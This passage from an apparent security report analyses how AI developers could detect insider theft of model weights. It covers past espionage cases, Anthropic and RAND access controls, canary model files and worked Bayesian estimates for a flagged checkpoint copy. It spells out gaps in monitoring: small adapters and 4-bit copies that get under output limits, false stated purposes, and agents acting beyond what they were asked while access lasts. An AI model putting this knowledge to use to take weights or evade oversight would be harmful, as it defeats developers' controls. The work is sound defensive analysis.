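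A researcher's answers to questions are another signal. Ding's explanation for his upload gave Google a story it could later check against the conference. If xAI's account is true, Li's certificate also committed him to a claim that could be checked. An honest researcher's answer also gives an investigator something to check, such as a test run that used the copy. But the person asking can get it wrong, as the FBI agent did in Lee's case, so the company should keep an exact record of the question and the answer.

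None of the cases is publicly known to have involved the theft of a full set of weights. The signals about people, such as a new job or a false explanation, probably also apply to weight theft, because they don't depend on what was taken. Signals based on page counts and file downloads are less applicable.

### Which thefts become cases

Case collections include only the thefts that somebody detected and made public. In a 2010 survey cited by Hanley and colleagues, organisations handled 72% of insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police. Shaw and Stock add that prosecuted cases are probably more severe than average. The CERT researchers also chose cases likely to have left technical evidence, so their sample can't be used to show how often theft leaves such evidence.

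This can make an important signal look unimportant. Suppose 50 thieves hide their tracks and 50 don't, and companies catch 10% of the first group and 50% of the second. The known cases would then include 5 thieves who hid their tracks and 25 who didn't. Concealment would appear in 17% of those cases, although half of all thieves did it. The low figure in CERT's sample could reflect honest-looking thefts, poor records or successful concealment, and the sample alone isn't enough to tell which.

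Some methods leave no session record. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (October 2026) announced charges over a recorder hidden in a conference room.

The other selection effect arises once investigators have a suspect, because they then search that person's devices, accounts, travel and old logs far more thoroughly than anyone else's. Google found Ding's first year of uploads this way, and the FBI found Lee's tapes while looking for something else. OpenAI says it learned of the device files through a forensic investigation that Apple's lawsuit prompted.

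Such searches find ordinary rule-breaking as well as real thefts. Suppose 30% of honest researchers have at some point put a work file in a personal account. If weights turn up at a competitor and 20 people could have taken them, a full search would find about six people with such files, at least five of them innocent of the theft. If the company searched only one of the six, that person's files would look like strong evidence, because nobody would know that five others had such files too.

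For a fair comparison, investigators need to examine people who are not under suspicion in the same way as those who are. Shaw and Stock acknowledge that the research they review lacks controlled studies of people who show the same warning signs and never steal. Companies have good reasons not to fill that gap by searching innocent employees' private devices, but they can compare work records. For example, before treating a researcher's weights-only copy as suspicious, an investigator can count how many of the researcher's colleagues made one in the same month.

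### Suspicion of the wrong person

A false alert takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but a researcher who is falsely accused can lose her job, her savings and sometimes her freedom, and dropping the charges doesn't undo that. Wen Ho Lee lost his career and spent nine months in jail before prosecutors dropped all but one count. In 2006, the government and five news organisations paid him about $1.6 million to settle a lawsuit over leaks about him.

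Investigators misread the records in the case of Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the US National Weather Service. After a former classmate in China asked her a question about dams, she used a colleague's password to download information on the subject for her work. Logging in with someone else's password is a standard warning sign, but her office had been sharing that password. FBI agents arrested her in 2014. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, and the government agreed to pay her about $1.8 million in 2022.

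Xi Xiaoxing, a physicist at Temple University, was charged in 2015 over emails that allegedly contained the design of a restricted laboratory device. Prosecutors dropped the case after other physicists explained that the drawings showed a different device. An investigator who can't distinguish saved activations from model weights could make a similar mistake. Someone who knows how checkpoints work should examine the evidence before anyone makes an accusation.

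All three scientists were Americans of Chinese or Taiwanese origin. A former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos said the government had singled Lee out because of his ethnicity. A Justice Department review rejected that claim but found serious faults in the investigation. Kim (2018), in *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, studied people charged under the US Economic Espionage Act between 1996 and 2015. About one in five defendants of Asian origin were never proved guilty of espionage or another serious crime, roughly twice the rate for other defendants.

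Most of the people accused in this section's theft cases are of Chinese origin, but the cases can't show that origin is a useful signal, because they partly reflect where investigators looked. Suppose two groups of researchers steal at the same rate, and a company examines half the suspicious transfers in one group and a tenth of those in the other. It will find five times as many thefts per person in the first group, and the result will seem to justify the extra attention.

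Even a real difference in theft rates by country of origin would be of little use. Suppose 400 of the company's 1,000 researchers came from one country and each was three times as likely to steal as a colleague from elsewhere. In a year with one thief, suspecting any one of the 400 because of their origin would be wrong 599 times out of 600. If the company watched only those 400, it would also miss a third of the thefts.

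## What developers' controls add, and a flagged copy worked through

The records of sessions A and B contain no reason for the 140 GB copy and, up to 22:31, no destination beyond team storage. A developer can collect the reason by making researchers state a purpose before they open the weights, and can learn the destination by controlling and logging every route out of the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described both kinds of control, and the American research institute RAND has recommended stricter ones.

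### Approval before access

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Access ends automatically after a limited period.

A reviewer can then compare the commands with a purpose, an approver and an end time. If researcher-17 had permission until midnight to compare two checkpoints, a load from another project at 3 a.m. would look wrong even without a behavioural baseline. The key also helps with AI agents. An agent can write a justification, but only a person can touch the key, so someone must have been there when the access began. Until the access expired, the agent could still do something nobody asked for.

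Anthropic's main argument for the system is that it makes someone who takes over one account less likely to reach the weights. It would do less against the researcher in session B, because a colleague would see a request to investigate a real loss spike and would probably approve it. A missing approval isn't proof of theft either, because an honest engineer working under an exception to the controls might have no approval on file. In 2025, Anthropic was still working to reduce such exceptions.

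### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are much larger than most files that need to leave a company, so Anthropic limits how fast data can flow out of the secure systems that hold the weights, and can block traffic that looks unusual. When it announced these limits in May 2025, Anthropic called them preliminary and expected to lower them until stealing a model before anyone noticed became very difficult.

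Before setting such limits, a company has to find out which systems send data out and why. Anthropic says this work improved its detection of attacks. A reviewer who has a list of legitimate routes can tell when a file went somewhere nobody had approved, which is much more informative than the file's size.

Slow transfers also give reviewers more time. xAI says it found Li's transfer after 17 days, in a routine log review. A 140 GB file would take that long to leave only if transfers were limited to about 8 GB a day.

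### RAND's stricter version

RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and proposed five security levels. At level 2, the company stores weights only on servers, never on laptops, and either prevents untracked copies or regularly searches its network for them. Such a search could find the 22:31 file in both sessions, and someone could then ask what it was for. Level 2 isn't designed to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

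At Level 3, researchers can't make extra copies on their own, and even authorised users can't read the weights directly. They can use functions that the security team has judged hard to abuse, work on an isolated network, or run any code on a server that limits its output. A full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive, and at most 20 people can make one.

In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher can take 1 GB of output a month from such a server. At that rate, the 14 GB tensor dump from 22:14 would take 14 months to reach team storage. The researcher in session A could instead analyse the tensors on the server and take out only a summary. She could also run the old software there on the existing checkpoint, so she wouldn't need the copy.

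Her usual tools might not allow this. RAND acknowledges that popular software for debugging and interpretability fails level 3 because it needs full access to the weights. Anthropic's plans from October 2024, still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), included research tools that work without such access. A company that reached level 3 would no longer need to tell session A from session B at 22:31, because neither researcher could make the copy alone.

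### Small files and partial copies

Output limits work best when a thief has to take a large file to get a useful model. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs only 4 bits per weight, because models still perform fairly well at that precision. At 4 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model shrinks from 140 GB to 35 GB. RAND also warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities if the model is built from many specialised parts. A quarter of 35 GB is 8.75 GB, which is less than the tensor dump in the two sessions. To allow for such reductions, RAND suggests treating a model as at least ten times smaller than it is.

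Another RAND example limits a server's output to 400 KB an hour. At that rate, the full 140 GB would take about 40 years to transfer out and the 4-bit version about 10. The 84 MB adapter described earlier would take less than nine days.

Output limits can't protect files this small, so the company needs to know what they contain. For example, it could label each adapter when a training job creates it, then log who reads it.

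### Insiders outside the scope

Anthropic's 2025 standard divides insiders by their access. "Basic" insiders have no access to systems that process weights, while "sophisticated" insiders have lasting access or can request temporary access. Researcher-17 counts as sophisticated, as does anyone else who can request access to the weights through the approval system, regardless of skill. The standard covers only basic insiders. The approval rule still applies to sophisticated insiders, but Anthropic doesn't claim that the standard protects the weights against them.

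An earlier version explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its list of revisions that this changed because the weapons risk behind the standard came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and the few employees who might be able to steal one didn't affect that risk much. This is a reasonable argument about widespread misuse, but a single thief is enough to get the model to a competitor.

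In version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the 2025 protections. It also recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, all leading developers guard against malicious staff with the highest access, up to the chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit on its own to the industry-wide recommendations.

Sophisticated insiders were still out of scope in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), in which the security blog ai.rud.is describes the company's own assessment. Anthropic listed ten controls in that assessment, including restrictions on where cloud storage can be and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. It withheld caveats about six of them, so outsiders can't judge how completely those six work.

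Anthropic plans to watch insiders more closely. Its October safety roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) set a target of 1 January 2027 for keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to look for concerning behaviour by people and AI systems. Central records would make it much easier to connect a copy with its approval and later jobs. The AI analysis needs careful testing, since the language models in Canale's simulation dismissed many real attacks.

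### Decoy model files

The Columbia researchers planted decoy documents, and a security team can do the same with a model file. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes how to do this with Pickle, a file format that can run code when a program opens it. The team adds code that looks up a unique internet address. If anyone loads the model, the lookup alerts the team, and the model otherwise works normally.

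NVIDIA expects few false alarms if the file is well placed but doesn't report a measured rate. Which legitimate actions could trigger the alert depends on how the decoy works. Loading NVIDIA's decoy triggers the alert, so a nightly backup that only copies the file shouldn't. An evaluation script that loads every checkpoint in a folder would, and so would a tool that opens old models to convert them. If a decoy instead responds to any read, backups, virus scans and storage indexing could all set it off. The team can exempt the service accounts that do this work, but then the decoy won't detect misuse of those accounts.

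NVIDIA itself prefers safer formats such as safetensors, which this method doesn't cover. Like the Columbia decoys, a planted model mainly helps against someone using a stolen account, so it wouldn't help with session B.

### Five questions about the copy

Once a company keeps these records, a reviewer can ask more specific questions about the 22:31 file than whether it is unusually large. The table continues the invented example, but in session B the researcher has now resigned and sends the file out of the company.

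| Question | Record to check | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the copy go? | Storage and network logs | Stayed on team storage | Unapproved outside destination |
| Did a later job read it? | Job scheduler | Yes, the next morning | No |
| Does its size fit the stated task? | Approval and file size | Yes | No stated task |
| Is an approval or experiment linked to it? | Approval system, experiment tracker | Yes, the loss-spike incident | No |
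| Did the system delete it on schedule? | Storage log | Yes, after a week | No, she deleted it by hand that night |

A size check is useful only when the task is stated. If the model has 80 layers of equal size, four layers from each of two checkpoints come to 14 GB, which is the amount the researcher wrote at 22:14. A full 140 GB copy would be far too large for that comparison but the right size for rerunning the model. The check can also reveal a small adapter that has nothing to do with the task.

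The deletion date is probably the weakest evidence, because early and late deletions are both common in honest work. A scheduled deletion also doesn't show whether someone copied the file first.

The company can check the destination as soon as a transfer starts, but it can't know until the next day whether a job will read the copy. If it waits for all five answers, the file may already be gone.

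### Putting numbers on session B

All the rates below are assumptions, because nobody has published real ones for checkpoint copies.

| Signal | Share of thefts | Share of honest copies | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved outside destination | 50% | 0.05% | 1,000 |
| No later job reads the copy | 90% | 18% | 5 |
| No linked task | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Recent resignation | 30% | 3% | 10 |

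The ratio for resignation is well below the 67 calculated earlier for a person's last month. That figure included people who hadn't yet told the company they were leaving, and it didn't allow for the extra copies that honest leavers make when they hand over projects.

The prior odds are 1 to 500,000, as before. If the four signals are independent, their combined ratio is

1,000 × 5 × 4 × 10 = 200,000

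The odds of theft become 200,000 to 500,000, or 0.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 29%. Without the destination signal, the combined ratio is 200, so the odds are 1 to 2,500 and the probability is about 0.04%. On these assumptions, an unread copy made by someone who has just resigned is almost certainly innocent unless it goes to a destination it shouldn't.

The answers in session A are also evidence. A later job reads 10% of stolen copies and 82% of honest ones, which gives a ratio of 0.12. The ratio is 0.25 for a linked task, 0.5 for the absence of an outside transfer and 0.72 for the absence of a resignation. Together, these lower the odds of theft to about 1 to 45 million.

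The destination signal is this strong only if the company keeps its list of approved destinations up to date. If a team started using a new cloud account and nobody added it to the list, the team's ordinary transfers would count as unapproved. If this raised the share of honest copies with an unapproved destination from 0.05% to 1%, the ratio would fall from 1,000 to 50, and the 29% would fall to 2%.

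### When the signals share a cause

The 29% is probably too high, because the signals aren't independent. An honest researcher who resigns might send an old model to her personal storage as a record of her work. She would be breaking the rules, but not taking the model to a competitor. Her copy would go to an outside destination soon after her resignation, with no linked task and no later job, all because she is leaving and wants a record of her work.

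Suppose that, among honest copies sent to unapproved destinations, 75% have no later job, 64% have no linked task and 15% come from people who have recently resigned. If the rates for thefts stay the same, the last three ratios fall from 5, 4 and 10 to 1.2, 1.25 and 2. The combined ratio is then

1,000 × 1.2 × 1.25 × 2 = 3,000

The probability of theft falls from 29% to about 0.6%. Once the company knows where the copy went, the other three signals only triple the odds.

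The starting point is also uncertain. The prior odds apply to all sessions, so the calculation assumes that copies of weights are equally common in theft sessions and honest ones. If one of the five theft sessions includes a copy (20%) but only 2% of honest sessions do, a copy has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the 0.6% to about 6% and the 29% to 80%. A company can at least count how often honest researchers copy weights, which would remove some of the guesswork.

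The probability of theft for the same file can therefore range from 0.6% to 80%, depending on untested assumptions. These numbers can help a company decide what to look at next, but they are far too uncertain to justify an accusation.

### From an automatic check to an inquiry

A response that barely inconveniences an honest researcher can be worthwhile even when theft is very unlikely. If 2% of the company's 2.5 million yearly sessions include a copy of weights, that is about 50,000 copies a year. The workload below follows from the assumed rates and treats a missing job and a missing task as independent.

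| Response | When to use it | Honest cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | Every copy of weights | 50,000 |
| Question to the researcher or project lead | No later job and no linked task | 1,800 |
| Hold on the transfer | Unapproved outside destination | 25 |
| Formal inquiry | Outside transfer and an explanation that fails a check | Probably very few |

The automatic check adds approvals to the comparison with job and incident records described earlier. It shouldn't close a case just because a loss spike was real, and it should keep monitoring the file in case someone moves it.

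The 1,800 questions come to about seven per working day, or roughly two per researcher per year. At that rate, a short message asking what a copy is for can be routine. When the researcher is away or an AI agent made the copy, it is better to ask the project lead. An honest researcher may have forgotten the file, so a slow or vague reply is little more than a reason to check further.

A hold is justified by much weaker evidence than an inquiry. Suppose a one-hour hold costs $2,500, the price of an idle hour in the OPT-175B logbook, and would prevent a $100 million loss if the transfer were a theft. It is worth the cost if the probability of theft is above

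2,500 / 100,000,000 = 0.0025%

The destination signal alone, with its ratio of 1,000, raises the probability to about 0.2%, 80 times that threshold. The hold has to start before the file leaves, so the company should apply it automatically and have someone available to release legitimate transfers quickly.

A formal inquiry can do lasting harm to an innocent person. If that harm is valued at $1 million and the inquiry has a 50% chance of preventing the $100 million loss, the break-even probability of theft is 2%. Session B would justify an inquiry at 29% but not at 0.6%. The company might reasonably want a higher threshold, because most of the harm would fall on the researcher while the company got the benefit.

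While the transfer is on hold, an investigator can ask the researcher to explain it and check the explanation against the records. If the researcher says a partner organisation needed the model, there should be an agreement and someone at the partner who was expecting the model. If no such person exists, the case for an inquiry is much stronger than it would be with the four signals alone.

### The cost of stating a purpose

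Researchers may object that these controls slow them down. Filling in a form is the smaller problem. If each of the 50,000 copies a year took two minutes of the researcher's time and two of an approver's, the total would be about 3,300 hours, or less than two full-time jobs in a company with 1,000 researchers.

Waiting for approval could cost far more. Suppose 1 copy in 100 delayed a training run by ten hours because the approver was asleep. At $2,500 an hour, the delays would cost $12.5 million a year, more than the $10 million that stopping thefts was worth in the earlier example.

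Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a plan to simulate the company's main workflows under extreme security and estimate the effect on productivity. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had run workloads in prototype environments to test this effect, and it planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolation soon. Its roadmap doesn't give a figure for lost productivity.

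A company can avoid most of the waiting by treating copies differently depending on where they go. When a copy stays inside the secure systems, software can fill in its purpose from an open incident or scheduled job, and a colleague can review it the next day. Only a transfer to a new outside destination needs approval first. In the example, 25 one-hour holds would cost at most $62,500 a year.

The other objection is that a thief can lie about her purpose. The researcher in session B could link her copy to the loss spike, which would lower the ratio for that signal from 4 to 0.25. Even if all the signals were independent, the probability of theft would drop from 29% to 2.4%. A stated purpose can help a thief if the company accepts it without checking.

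If she writes that she needs the copy to test the old software, the company can check whether she ran the test. But she could run it to support her story, and the job log would then look the same as in session A. Her story wouldn't explain why the file had to leave the company, so the hold on outside transfers should apply even to copies with an approved purpose.
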